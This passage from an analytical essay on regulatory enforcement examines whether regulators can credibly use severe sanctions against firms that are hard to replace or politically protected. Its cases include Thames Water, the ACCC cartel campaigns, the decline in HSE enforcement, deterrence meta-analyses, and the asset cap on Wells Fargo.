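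The creditors had also asked for relief from fines as part of their offer. An independent commission on the water industry had suggested that such leniency might sometimes be needed to let a failing company recover. The MPs rejected this in September, arguing that the public would see it as a reward for failure, and urged ministers to turn the creditors down. Collecting every fine may delay repairs, but a company that expects relief from fines once its finances are bad enough has less reason to keep them sound.

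The creditors improved their offer at the start of December. It now includes £3.5 billion of equity, a write-off of £6.4 billion of debt and a "golden share" that would give the government a veto over some decisions, according to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). Thames's board recommended the plan to Ofwat. Wraight (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, that it was not binding and that Ofwat had yet to decide. Thames has also agreed with creditors to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028. A court will consider that arrangement on 13 January 2027, according to *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn* (2026).

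The threat of special administration had some effect. Reuters says the creditors had been working since July on better terms, possibly including the golden share, to keep the company out of public ownership. But the threat now falls on the wrong people to deter the original misconduct, because Thames's shareholders had already given up on their investment and the creditors stand to lose most. If a sanction can be used only at insolvency, the owners who took the dividends have little left to lose by then. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), published in November by the same committee of MPs, called for "the real threat of special administration" and faster intervention rather than ever larger fines.

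### Steel mills that might have closed

These three companies attracted attention because regulators held back, so their cases are not evidence of how common such restraint is. In *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry* (1991), the economists Mary Deily and Wayne Gray looked for a general pattern by studying air pollution enforcement at individual American steel plants while the industry was shrinking and companies were closing mills.

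Regulators might go easier on a plant that was close to shutting, but strict enforcement might also push a plant towards closure. Deily and Gray therefore modelled enforcement and closure decisions together. One equation related enforcement to the plant's predicted chance of closing and its importance to local employment, and the other related closure to the enforcement the plant could expect.

They found that regulators took fewer enforcement actions against plants that were likely to close and against major local employers. Plants that faced heavier expected enforcement were more likely to shut, so the regulators' fears of causing closures had some basis.

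The result on likely closures may reflect a sensible use of inspectors' time, since a mill that is about to close will soon stop polluting anyway. That doesn't explain why a mill with many local workers would get easier treatment, so the result on local jobs is stronger evidence for the critique. The study measured routine enforcement, which is far milder than shutting a plant. It suggests that concern for jobs can weaken the lower and middle layers of the pyramid as well as the top, at least in an industry where an extra cost could push a plant into closure. A profitable company with no plans to leave would have a weaker claim to the same leniency.

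### Didi in China

Some governments do act against very large companies. Didi, which ran China's dominant ride-hailing app, raised about $4.4 billion by listing its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July the regulator ordered app stores to remove the app.

The restrictions lasted about eighteen months. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, by which time its shares had lost more than 80 percent of their initial price. The following month the agency fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, and fined two of its top executives 1 million yuan each. The agency let Didi register new users again in January 2023. Shares in Chinese technology companies generally fell steeply over the same period, so the order was not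 the only reason for investors' losses.

Even in this case, the state did not close the service. People who already had the app could still book rides, and drivers could still earn money. The agency stopped Didi from growing and left its rivals free to compete for new customers, which did enormous damage to shareholders but much less to passengers. Didi was also easier to replace than a water supplier, because smaller ride-hailing companies were already operating in China.

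The political conditions were unusual too. The Cyberspace Administration answers to the leadership of the Communist Party, and Didi had no realistic chance of beating it in court or appealing to an opposition party. The government was already campaigning against its largest internet companies, and had halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group the previous November. Didi's largest shareholders, SoftBank and Uber, were foreign. A democratic government would have had to justify an order like this to judges and voters, whose oversight exists partly to stop officials from ruining a company overnight. The case shows that a state can impose a very severe sanction on a dominant firm and bear the consequences, but it is poor evidence that an ordinary regulator could do the same.

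### Revoking the corporate charter

A licence allows a company to carry on one kind of business, while a charter allows it to exist as a corporation. Some American critics want governments to revoke charters more often. In *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2005), the former federal prosecutor Mary Kreiner Ramirez argued for a "corporate death penalty". She reasoned that the state creates corporations by law and can therefore set the terms on which they continue. Nobody can imprison a corporation, and one that replaces its guilty executives can carry on much as before. Some states imprison people for decades after a third offence, and she thought the state might likewise need to "kill" a few corporations to deter the others.

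Revoking a license as a warning to others makes more sense in an industry with many companies than for a region's only water supplier. For the warning to work, the owners must also lose something substantial. If they can start another corporation and sell it the factories at full value, the state has abolished little more than the old company's name. If the assets do lie idle, workers and customers bear much of the harm.

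Ramirez cites a study by Marshall Clinard, which concluded that about two-thirds of large corporations had broken the law. A government that adopted her proposal would therefore have to choose among many candidates. It could limit the damage by picking repeat offenders whose work other companies could easily take over, but companies that are hard to replace would soon notice that it never picked them.

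## Political power and the compliance trap

A firm that is easy to replace can still be hard to punish if it has political power. Builders can usually buy concrete from several suppliers, and construction would carry on if one of them closed. But the owner of a concrete company may be a friend of the treasurer, or lead a trade association that ministers listen to. Punishing that company would do the public very little harm, but parliament could respond by narrowing the regulator's powers, the treasury could cut its budget, and the government could replace its chair.

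Victoria's gambling regulator made it easier to cancel Crown's licence by arranging for someone else to run the casino. A standby manager does not help when a company's political allies can have the regulator dismissed. Political protection can also block sanctions lower in the pyramid. Being hard to replace protects a company mainly from sanctions that would stop it operating, but a minister can object even to a regulator's press release or a modest fine.

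The two kinds of protection often go together, which makes them hard to separate in data. Deily and Gray found leniency towards steel mills with many local workers, but this could be because closing such a mill would damage the town's economy or because its workers vote. A change of government is more revealing, because it alters the politics and leaves the firms much as they were. Garrett found that corporate prosecutions fell steeply after Trump succeeded Obama, which suggests that politics matters a lot but doesn't show that any particular firm used its connections to obtain leniency.

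### How the compliance trap works

The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker described how a regulator can lose political support by trying hard to make firms obey the law. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), she studied the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and its campaign against cartels, in which rival firms secretly fix prices or share out customers. She drew on 83 interviews: 37 with ACCC staff, 21 with specialist lawyers and other advisers, and 25 with people in the businesses and industries affected. She focused on four cases, in freight, concrete, electrical transformers and fire protection.

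The trap begins with fines that are too low to deter. The ACCC had to ask a court for civil penalties, which were capped at A$10 million per offence for a company. In the transformers case, the estimated profits from the cartel were more than twice the penalties. In fire protection, where the cartel had raised prices by 5 to 15 percent for 15 years, the profits were more than 50 times the penalties. Maximum fines would have created a deterrence trap because many of the fire protection firms were too small to pay them.

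The ACCC therefore made enforcement unpleasant in other ways. It publicised its cases, pursued individual managers as well as companies, and insisted on admissions of liability and audited compliance programmes. This worked on the freight company TNT, whose chief executive settled with the ACCC's chair in one afternoon, without lawyers. The ACCC first suggested A$23 million and accepted A$6 million. A company insider told Parker that weekly stories in the financial press and the drain on managers' time were reason enough to settle, even apart from any penalty a court might impose.

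Publicity of this kind hurts firms because it presents their conduct as wrong. The ACCC was campaigning to make cartels a crime, but the law still treated them as civil breaches, and a generation earlier price agreements had been a normal part of Australian business. Many firms thought the ACCC was unfairly treating them as criminals. Robert Wilson, whose transformer company cooperated from the first day, admitted he had known the cartel was illegal but said he had joined it to save jobs after his workforce shrank from 350 to 190. When Allan Fels, the ACCC's chair, told newspapers that consumers had paid higher prices, Wilson objected that the ACCC had not shown this in court.

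Large companies then took their complaints to ministers, including the prime minister. The government set up a review of competition law, which led to changes in the ACCC's procedures and its use of publicity. It did not reappoint the deputy chair, Allan Asher, and left his post empty for three years. It reappointed Fels for three years and eight months instead of the usual five, and in 2003 replaced him with someone business found more acceptable.

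A regulator in this position can keep its powers by dropping its moral demands, settling quietly, and taking only the most blatant cases to court. But firms then have little reason to change, so the regulator is ineffective whether it fights or gives in. Parker argues that no enforcement technique can solve this problem, because only politicians and the public can supply the support the regulator lacks.

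Parker's evidence is strongest on the resentment and the lobbying. Her choice of cases makes it harder to say how common the trap is. She picked four cases that her interviewees considered great successes, and reasoned that a problem found even there probably exists elsewhere. But the ACCC had been unusually tough and public in these cases, so they may have caused more resentment than most.

The evidence for the retreat is weaker. Parker wrote soon after Fels had left, and said only that the ACCC "may well" have become softer. Business pressure may have led to the chair's departure, but the review that followed business complaints also recommended criminal penalties for cartels and much higher civil penalties. The government agreed to make cartels a crime, which added a severe sanction to the top of the ACCC's pyramid. That sanction has been difficult to use. *Two Steps Forward, Four Steps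 Back* (2023) examined two contested criminal cartel cases nearly two decades after the review and found substantial obstacles to future convictions, some of them in the legislation.

Parker wanted regulators to have criminal penalties mainly because making conduct a crime shows firms that society takes it seriously, which supports officials' attempts to persuade them. She also thought that firms would find it harder to deny responsibility if they met the people they had harmed. In one case, insurance executives travelled to remote Aboriginal communities where their agents had misled residents, then apologised publicly and paid generous compensation. Such a meeting would be harder to arrange for a cartel that had slightly overcharged millions of people.

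### Fels's use of publicity

Fels argued that publicity protected the ACCC from lobbying by winning the support of the public and small businesses, which made it harder for big companies to get the law softened in private. He also wanted firms to fear the ACCC. His critics called this trial by media and warned that firms that felt mistreated would stop cooperating. The critics exaggerated how often the ACCC prejudged cases, at least in its written statements. Parker cites a study by Karen Yeung that found that only 12 percent of the ACCC's media releases concerned unfinished enforcement cases, and most of those gave no opinion on the case.

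*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen 2011) looked for signs of either effect in a survey of Australia's largest businesses. Questionnaires went to 2,321 companies between mid-2004 and mid-2005, after Fels had left, and 999 replied. A statistical program grouped 898 of them by their opinions of the ACCC. The largest group, 46 percent, thought it threatening and not very fair. Another 35 percent thought it fairer but not much of a threat. Only 19 percent thought it both tough and fair, which is how a regulator should look according to the theory of responsive regulation.

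The firms that didn't feel threatened reported doing less to manage compliance than the threatened firms, and their attitudes to the law were no better. Firms that thought the ACCC tough and fair did about as much as the threatened firms, but were less inclined to resist the regulator or look for loopholes. These differences were modest. After Parker and Nielsen allowed for other features of the firms, feeling unthreatened had a standardised effect of −0.16 on compliance management, compared with 0.37 for a firm's resources.

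Firms that thought enforcement likely and severe felt a stronger duty to obey the law, so fear of enforcement did not seem to weaken it. Firms that thought the ACCC unjust were more inclined to resist it. Firms that had dealt with the ACCC in the previous six years also showed more resistance, which fits Parker's interviews. But the ACCC may have been more likely to investigate firms that were already resistant.

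The survey is a limited test of Fels's strategy. It measured what firms thought of the ACCC but not how much of its publicity they had seen, and it relied on firms' descriptions of their own behaviour. The measure of resistance combined two questions whose answers were only weakly related. Still, firms' average opinions were more favourable than the chief executives' attacks in the newspapers suggested. A regulator may therefore be in political danger even when most firms have no serious quarrel with it, if the few that do are powerful enough.

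### The balance of power between business and the state

A regulator falls into Parker's trap when it lacks political support. Other critics think regulators usually lack it. The criminologists Frank Pearce, Steve Tombs and David Whyte see regulation as the outcome of a struggle between groups with conflicting interests, such as employers and workers. On this view, enforcement depends on which side is stronger, and the pyramid makes it look like a matter of technique.

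*A deadly consensus* (Tombs and Whyte, 2010) argues that theories of cooperative enforcement assume that power is widely dispersed and that most firms want to comply. These assumptions suit a government that wants less regulation, because it can adopt the persuasion these theories recommend and neglect the punishment. *Transcending the deregulation debate?* (Tombs and Whyte, 2013) claims that responsive regulation has a "logical affinity" with deregulation, whatever its proponents intended.

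In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) puts more of the blame on how people used the theory. He argues that officials liked the pyramid because it endorsed their professional discretion, and that scholars liked it because it offered a practical improvement and suited a political climate in which people preferred to treat the regulation of capitalism as a technical matter. Both groups therefore neglected the larger political questions that Ayres and Braithwaite had raised.

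Tombs and Whyte's main evidence comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law. The table combines their figures with newer ones from the campaigning magazine Hazards. Notices are orders to correct a breach or to stop dangerous work.

| HSE activity | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | 1999/2000 to 2007/08 | Down by half | Tombs and Whyte |
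| Notices | 2002/03 to 2007/08 | Down 42% | Tombs and Whyte |
| Investigations of major injuries | 2001/02 to 2006/07 | Down 43% | Tombs and Whyte |
| Front-line inspectors | 2003 to 2008 | Down 12% | Tombs and Whyte |
| Inspections | 2014/15 to 2023/24 | Down 28% | Hazards |
| Successful prosecutions | 2014/15 to 2023/24 | Down by more than half | Hazards |

The university press release *Workplace safety at risk due to de-regulation of health and safety policies* (2010) reports an even steeper fall in inspections of 69 percent over roughly the decade to 2010.

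Staff cuts explain only part of the decline. Between 2002/03 and 2007/08, prosecutions fell by 38 percent, about three times the percentage fall in inspectors, so the average inspector brought about 30 percent fewer. During those years, ministers pressed regulators to reduce "burdens on business". A 2005 review for the Treasury called for cutting inspections by up to a third, and the HSE's governing body promised a 33 percent cut. One inspector told Tombs and Whyte that "being a good thief taker counts for nothing". In 2011, another review removed the word "enforcement" from the priorities of local authority regulators, according to the Open University's *Dangerous Times*.

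Safer workplaces are unlikely to explain the more recent fall. Hazards counted 17,761 fatal and major injuries in 2023/24, slightly above the average for the decade. For the earlier period, Tombs and Whyte thought the injury statistics were too flawed to show whether more people were getting hurt, and they did not claim to trace exactly how political decisions caused the decline. Their figures don't show that powerful employers received special treatment. If the government's hostility to enforcement was responsible, it may have lowered the highest usable sanction for small builders as well as large manufacturers.

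Responsive regulation is harder to blame for what happened. The HSE's preference for persuasion goes back to a government report of 1972, twenty years before Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Under the same safety law, notices rose by a third in the Labour government's first five years, before the steep fall. Cutting inspections also goes against the theory, because a regulator that rarely visits firms cannot tell when to escalate. But Tombs and Whyte have identified a gap in the theory. It depends on severe sanctions, so it has to explain what will keep them available when the government would prefer not to use them.

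### Scandals and rival interests

In 1992, Ayres and Braithwaite replied to what they called the "gloomy left", scholars who thought business too powerful for regulation to restrain. They denied that anyone could predict the outcome of a political struggle just by adding up each side's resources. Trade unions, consumer groups and environmental groups can press a government to act. When federal enforcement weakened in the United States, for example, these groups could push state governments to take over.

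Business is also divided. Parker points out that most firms object to price-fixing when they are the victims, and the transformer cartel's customers were electricity companies. Ayres and Braithwaite report that when Australia was deregulating industries such as airlines and telecommunications, business joined the consumer movement in supporting more money for the ACCC's predecessor. The government provided little of the extra money they wanted.

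Ayres and Braithwaite's most striking example is the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan, who took office in 1981 promising to reduce regulation. By 1982, the agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. The agency's head, Anne Burford, resigned in March 1983 during a scandal over its toxic waste programme. In 1984, enforcement actions were 30 percent above the 1977 peak. Jail terms for federal environmental crimes in 1986–1989 were more than nine times their 1983–1985 level.

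Reagan was president throughout, so even a government committed to deregulation could not keep enforcement down once the public had turned against it. This is good evidence against the view that business always wins. But the Clean Water Act figures count enforcement actions without showing how severe they were or whether the agency pursued the largest polluters. Polluters had also faced much less risk for a period before enforcement recovered. Not every agency recovered its resources, either. The workplace safety regulator imposed 57 penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's second term, after none in his first, but its staff was cut severely during his presidency.

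A scandal helps a regulator only if people notice the harm and blame weak enforcement for it. Tombs and Whyte found that the collapse of workplace safety enforcement in Britain caused no public outcry. Transport disasters that killed members of the public attracted far more attention and helped bring about a law on corporate manslaughter in 2007. The government expected no more than 13 successful prosecutions a year, and the final law excluded personal liability for directors. Parliament had added a severe sanction to the top of the pyramid while the HSE was using the layers below it less and less.

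## Whether cooperation depends on a usable top

The critique of responsive regulation rests on the premise that firms cooperate with persuasion because they expect a severe penalty if they refuse. If this is wrong, a missing top matters much less, because a regulator that could never close a bank or a water company might still get most of what it wants by inspecting, arguing and imposing ordinary fines.

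Most research on corporate deterrence measures enforcement in general, and hardly any of it isolates the most severe sanction. Evidence that enforcement works therefore doesn't show that firms must fear closure before they comply. A factory may repair its filters because an inspector is coming, even if its managers never think about losing its licence.

### Sanctions that firms believe in

Firms act on the power they think a regulator has, so a sanction may work without being used. In the earlier example, a revocation risk of about 3 percent was enough to deter a large firm. Britain's water pollution officers got cooperation by appearing invincible, even though fines were very small.

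But firms have to get these beliefs from somewhere. Parker (2008), in *How much does it hurt?*, quotes a member of an Australian cartel that began before 1993. He remembered fines at the time of about A$100,000, which he called "unquestionably palatable", and said the cartel would never have gone ahead if its members had known what they would later have to pay. Parliament raised the maximum for companies to A$10 million in 1993. This is one man's account, given with hindsight, but it suggests that severity mattered to him and that he judged it by the small fines of the day.

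Braithwaite (2022) relays a point about financial corporations that average more than two offences a week. If the authorities rarely detect these offences, and the expected punishment is small compared with the expected gain, deterrence is close to zero, or "minimally insufficient". Such a company sees more than a hundred times a year how little happens when it breaks the law. An unused sanction is probably more convincing to a firm that seldom offends and so has less experience of this.

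### Duty and reputation

Many firms would comply without any such threat, because their managers think the law is right or worry about the firm's reputation. Van Stekelenburg, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Norms, Knowledge, and Social Ties into the Deterrence Model of Cartels*, surveyed Dutch business executives. The standard model, in which executives weigh the gains from a cartel against the penalties, explained substantially less than a model that also included their personal norms, the norms of people around them and their social ties.

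Hodges (2017), in *Ethical Business Regulation and Competition Enforcement*, draws on psychological research to argue that people tend to obey a rule when it matches their own values and when the authorities make and apply it fairly. This would help explain the resentment of the Australian cartel members who had grown up thinking of price agreements as normal business. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, proposes that starting with persuasion and then escalating works best where the law and the community's morals agree. His hypothesis, which he builds from earlier studies, implies that persuasion will be weakest for new rules that an industry has not yet accepted.

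Reputational pressure can depend on punishment. London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011) reports a survey of more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones. They rated reputational damage and criminal sanctions as the most important reasons to obey competition law, closely followed by fines. But the reputational damage came from enforcement, so a company whose breaches never became public would not suffer it. This is one of the few surveys to ask about a sanction near the top of the pyramid, and its results support the critics. However, it records what businesses say about their motives, not how they behaved with and without criminal penalties.

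Duty has a further weakness in a company, because the company shapes what its employees think their duty is. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) notes that managers can train staff to see compliance as part of ethical conduct, or teach them that the law is a needless obstacle to profit. It concludes that the law's moral message will deter only if sanctions are large enough to stop companies profiting from misconduct. A penalty that exceeds the gain may still be far smaller than the loss of a licence.

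### The minimal sufficiency principle

Ayres and Braithwaite's stronger reason for keeping punishment out of sight was that it can destroy the sense of duty it is supposed to support. According to the minimal sufficiency principle, people are more likely to adopt a rule as their own when the pressure that first made them follow it was mild and inconspicuous. Someone who behaves well under heavy pressure can attribute her behaviour to the pressure, but if she needed only a slight push, she is more likely to conclude that she wanted to behave that way.

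The evidence comes from experiments, mostly on children and college students. Experimenters offer a reward, set a deadline or watch the participants, then remove the pressure and see whether they continue the task. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a summary of more than fifty such studies, in which incentives that people experienced as controlling often reduced their later motivation. Other experiments found similar effects on altruism and on resisting temptation. Most people expect such incentives to increase later motivation. Parents and students favoured larger rewards when the psychologist Ann Boggiano and her colleagues asked them how to build a lasting commitment to schoolwork.

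The principle is hard to reconcile with the benign big gun, since permanent loss of a licence is neither mild nor inconspicuous. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that power can be "threatening but never threatened". Suppose your boss gives you $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. You know that she could punish you for keeping the money, but you still feel trusted. If she says she will fire you unless you spend every cent on flowers, you no longer feel trusted. Likewise, an inspector should not mention the licence while a firm is cooperating.

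There is good reason to doubt that the experiments carry over to firms. A child whose reward is taken away is left mostly with their own interest in the task, but a company that the regulator stops threatening still has bonuses and sales targets, which may all reward breaking the rules. Hodges cites an economic analysis by Keith Hylton, who argued that a firm's own rewards can offset almost any penalty on employees who fix prices.

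A child who comes to value honesty also keeps that value wherever she goes, whereas a company can lose its commitment to acting ethically when a manager leaves. Hodges reports that American cartels last nine years on average before they are discovered, by which time the people who started them have typically changed firms twice. Being helpful in a laboratory also takes a student very little effort, while a new treatment plant may cost a company millions.

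Some of the psychology may still apply in business. *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* describes an economic experiment in which the rules called for full compliance but the sanctions enforced only the bare minimum. Participants were more likely to do the minimum, and less likely to comply fully, when the sanction fell on the whole firm than when it fell on the manager responsible. So the form of a sanction can affect whether managers follow the spirit of a rule. However, the experiment compared the targets of sanctions, so it provides little evidence about whether a larger sanction does more damage than a smaller one.

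*Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018) later applied the principle to crime in general. Braithwaite thinks punishment provokes defiance more often than it deters, but he rejects abandoning it as well as making it as harsh as possible. He argues that most offenders, given the choice, would forget about the harm they caused rather than repair it. His strategy relies on making a response feel inevitable, with a small number of cases escalating towards the peak. Even this version needs a regulator that can keep escalating when a firm refuses to give in.

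### Frequent sanctions and severe ones

Perhaps regulators could do without the top of the pyramid if they used the sanctions in the middle more often. *How to Punish a Corporation* draws this lesson from four decades of research on crime, in which the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. However, much of that research concerns individuals facing prison or execution.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, tested the idea on companies, using the survey of 999 large businesses that had also measured opinions of the ACCC. They related firms' beliefs about the costs and gains of breaking competition and consumer law to the compliance systems and practices the firms reported. The perceived likelihood of enforcement mattered more than the severity of the sanctions. Belief that compliance was good for business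 also made a difference, as did a firm's size, resources and management style. Parker and Nielsen concluded that higher penalties alone were unlikely to increase compliance.

The survey tests severity only as firms perceived it under one set of laws. After the firms had replied, Parliament raised the maximum fines for cartels in 2007 and introduced prison terms of up to ten years in 2009, so their answers can't show how much the threat of prison added. The survey also measured compliance systems, which a firm can have while still breaking the law.

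Making a fine more likely helps only if the fine is larger than the gain, as the earlier calculations for a large firm showed. Above that level, a higher chance of being fined can make up for a smaller fine. A 50 percent chance of a $4 million fine and a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine both cost the firm $2 million on average.

Admati (2026), in *Profitable Misconduct*, warns that regulators can undercut their own fines by giving discounts to companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes. These discounts may make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm. Small, frequent fines can also reduce firms' goodwill towards the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the US workplace safety agency for "flea-bite fines", which annoyed firms without frightening them. They thought the agency had given up cooperation without gaining any of the benefits of toughness.

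### What the combined studies show

The broadest evidence comes from *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a meta-analysis in which Simpson, Rorie and colleagues pooled the results of many studies. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, many of which did not report enough figures to use. They averaged the results separately for different kinds of enforcement and research designs. The table gives their averages for studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending.

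| Type of enforcement | How the studies measured the effect | Samples | Average effect | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
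| Several types together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

(The group differences are in standard deviations, so they are not comparable with the correlations. A *p*-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

Punishment alone had no clear effect. Inspections and similar policies seemed to help a great deal in one set of studies and not at all in another. One possible reason is that regulators inspect the worst firms most often, which would make inspections look useless in a simple correlation.

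Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues published a later version, *What Works?* (2016), based on 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Only combinations of several types of enforcement had a consistent, significant effect on both individuals and companies. The researchers compared this result to responsive regulation, and Braithwaite's website lists their article among the evidence that his theory works.

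That reading is too generous, because the combined category in the 2014 review included studies that only added together answers about different kinds of enforcement, such as how likely managers thought inspection and prosecution were. A score like that doesn't show that any regulator moved from persuasion to punishment. The effect was also small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, found the conclusions credible but acknowledged that how to combine punishment and persuasion still needed research.

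The meta-analysis also cannot show whether the top of the pyramid matters, because Simpson and colleagues put guilty verdicts, prosecutions, jail sentences and fines into one category of punitive sanctions. Their average does not show what the harshest of these adds to the mildest. If a severe sanction works as Ayres and Braithwaite hoped, regulators almost never use it, so researchers who count punishments will find very few cases to study. A better test would compare similar firms under regulators with and without a usable power to close them.

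Hodges goes furthest in doubting deterrence. Summarising a longer review in his book *Law and Corporate Behaviour*, he argues that there is surprisingly little evidence that penalties change future behaviour. He notes that the European Union's cartel cases stayed level, at 30, 33 and 30 in successive five-year periods, despite a policy of increasing deterrence. But he admits that nobody knows how many cartels there are. Steady case numbers could mean that deterrence failed, or that there were fewer cartels and officials caught a larger share of them.

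He also observes that most British regulators no longer treat deterrence as their sole aim. This shows what regulators came to believe, or what ministers wanted from them, but not whether firms obeyed the law more. The research he cites on punishment is mostly about ordinary crime and accident law. He discloses funding from an insurer, a law firm and the European Justice Forum, although Simpson and colleagues, using a different method, also found that punishment had weak effects.

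Like the meta-analysis, Hodges's review covers penalties in general and does not isolate the top sanction. He presents responsive regulation as an alternative to deterrence, although the original theory kept a severe sanction in reserve for firms that would not cooperate. He does accept that fear of punishment works when people see a high risk of being identified.

### Braithwaite's revision

Braithwaite gave up part of the theory in 2014. He had always meant it to apply far beyond business, including to wars, prisons and resistance to governments. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, he considered what happens when the sanction at the top of the pyramid is violence.

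The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues found that nonviolent resistance to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a peaceful movement did worse when it had a violent wing than when it stayed disciplined. These findings contradict the idea that a taller pyramid always helps, which implies that a protest movement able to turn to armed struggle should do better than one that cannot. Braithwaite concluded that they refute the benign big gun as a general theory of how people regulate one another, though he still argued that responsive regulation cannot rule out violence altogether.

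The concession is narrow for business regulation, because Braithwaite limited his argument to violent sanctions and did not reconsider the evidence on pollution, tax or banking. Taking away a company's licence may ruin its owners, but it is not violent. Success without violence also does not show that persuasion is enough, because strikes and boycotts can do enormous damage to a government or an employer.

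The revision also concerns a different failure from the one the critics describe. The critics complain that regulators would not carry out their threats, whereas armed movements do carry out theirs. But once Braithwaite accepts that a harsher sanction can make a regulator less effective, he can no longer assume that adding one to the top of a pyramid improves it. Australia's competition regulator lost political support by using publicity and moral condemnation, which are much milder than closing a company. Severe business sanctions might backfire in a similar way, although Chenoweth's research on resistance movements cannot show how often.

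### Recruiting others

A weak regulator can borrow power from partners, just as a strike or boycott gets its power from the many people who join it. Braithwaite built his pyramid for poor countries around this idea. In his "pyramid of networked escalation", the regulator escalates by bringing in more partners.

A small country's environment agency may have few inspectors and be unable to afford to close a foreign company's mine that is polluting a river. It might begin by asking local residents to take water samples. If the company ignores the results, the agency could send them to the company's insurer, which might raise the premium, and then to the manufacturers that buy the metal. It could also ask the regulator in the company's home country to investigate.

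Ayres and Braithwaite had proposed a more formal version for public interest groups, called tripartism. The state gives a group all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. The group can then punish the firm directly or press a regulator that fails to act. In simulations by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, punishing those who failed to punish offenders made compliance much more stable. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the seat because they knew that firms could capture or corrupt the groups too.

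These partners have their own interests, and the agency cannot order them to act. An insurer may prefer to keep a profitable client, and a very large company may be able to cover its own losses without insurance. A home government may protect the company, as Britain's finance minister did when American prosecutors were considering charges against HSBC. Customers have the least power where the firm is hardest to replace, as with Thames Water, whose household customers cannot switch to another supplier.

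Networks are therefore a better remedy for a regulator that lacks money or political support than for one whose public would suffer if the firm closed. Campaigners with a right to sue can act when a minister has told the regulator to hold back. But if they ask a court to shut down the region's only water company, the judge has to consider the same loss of water supply that stopped the regulator. A foreign regulator may be freer to act because the people who would lose the service live elsewhere, but those people have no vote over what it does.

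## Severe sanctions that leave the firm running

When closing a firm would do too much harm, a regulator needs a sanction that severely penalizes the firm's owners or managers but does very little harm to anyone else. One possibility, which American bank regulators have used, is to let a bank keep all its existing business but forbid it to grow.

### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission from 2002 to 2016 (Muccigrosso, *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, 2025). In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018), but it had to replace four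 directors within the year. The cap would last until an outside review of the bank's reforms satisfied Federal Reserve officials.

A bank earns its profit on its assets, so one that cannot add assets loses more each year that its rivals grow. This was not obvious when the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit that year. Executives thought they could finish the reforms in about a year, but the cap lasted more than seven. Over that time, other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

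Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, puts the missed profits at about $36 billion, almost nineteen times what HSBC paid in 2012. This estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown like its main rivals, which is optimistic for a bank in the middle of a scandal, but even a third of that amount would be an enormous penalty.

The cap was also easy to keep in place. Delay usually helps a firm that resists a regulator, but it cost Wells Fargo money every month, and the bank had to prove that it had reformed. Most customers noticed nothing. The bank kept its household depositors and gave up corporate ones, many of whom moved to regional banks. A growth limit therefore requires rivals that can absorb some extra business, but they don't need to be able to replace the whole firm.

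Some of the harm did reach other people. The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps Up Lending Efforts* reports that the bank had favoured borrowers with high credit scores while it was capped, which presumably made loans harder to get for everyone else. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses in April 2020, Wells Fargo said it could make only $10 billion of them before reaching its limit. The Federal Reserve (2020) helped borrowers without rewarding the bank by exempting the loans from the cap and making the bank pass any benefit from them to the Treasury or to approved charities. But the cap was not the main obstacle. When the programme's first $349 billion ran out, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans, roughly 1 percent of what the cap would have allowed.

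A growth limit has no effect on a firm that could not have grown. More than five years into the cap, Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said weak loan demand made it "not a material limitation" at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. A limit on total assets also gives a bank a reason to hold riskier ones, which earn more per dollar. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* found a small shift of this kind in 2018, when other large American banks did not become riskier.

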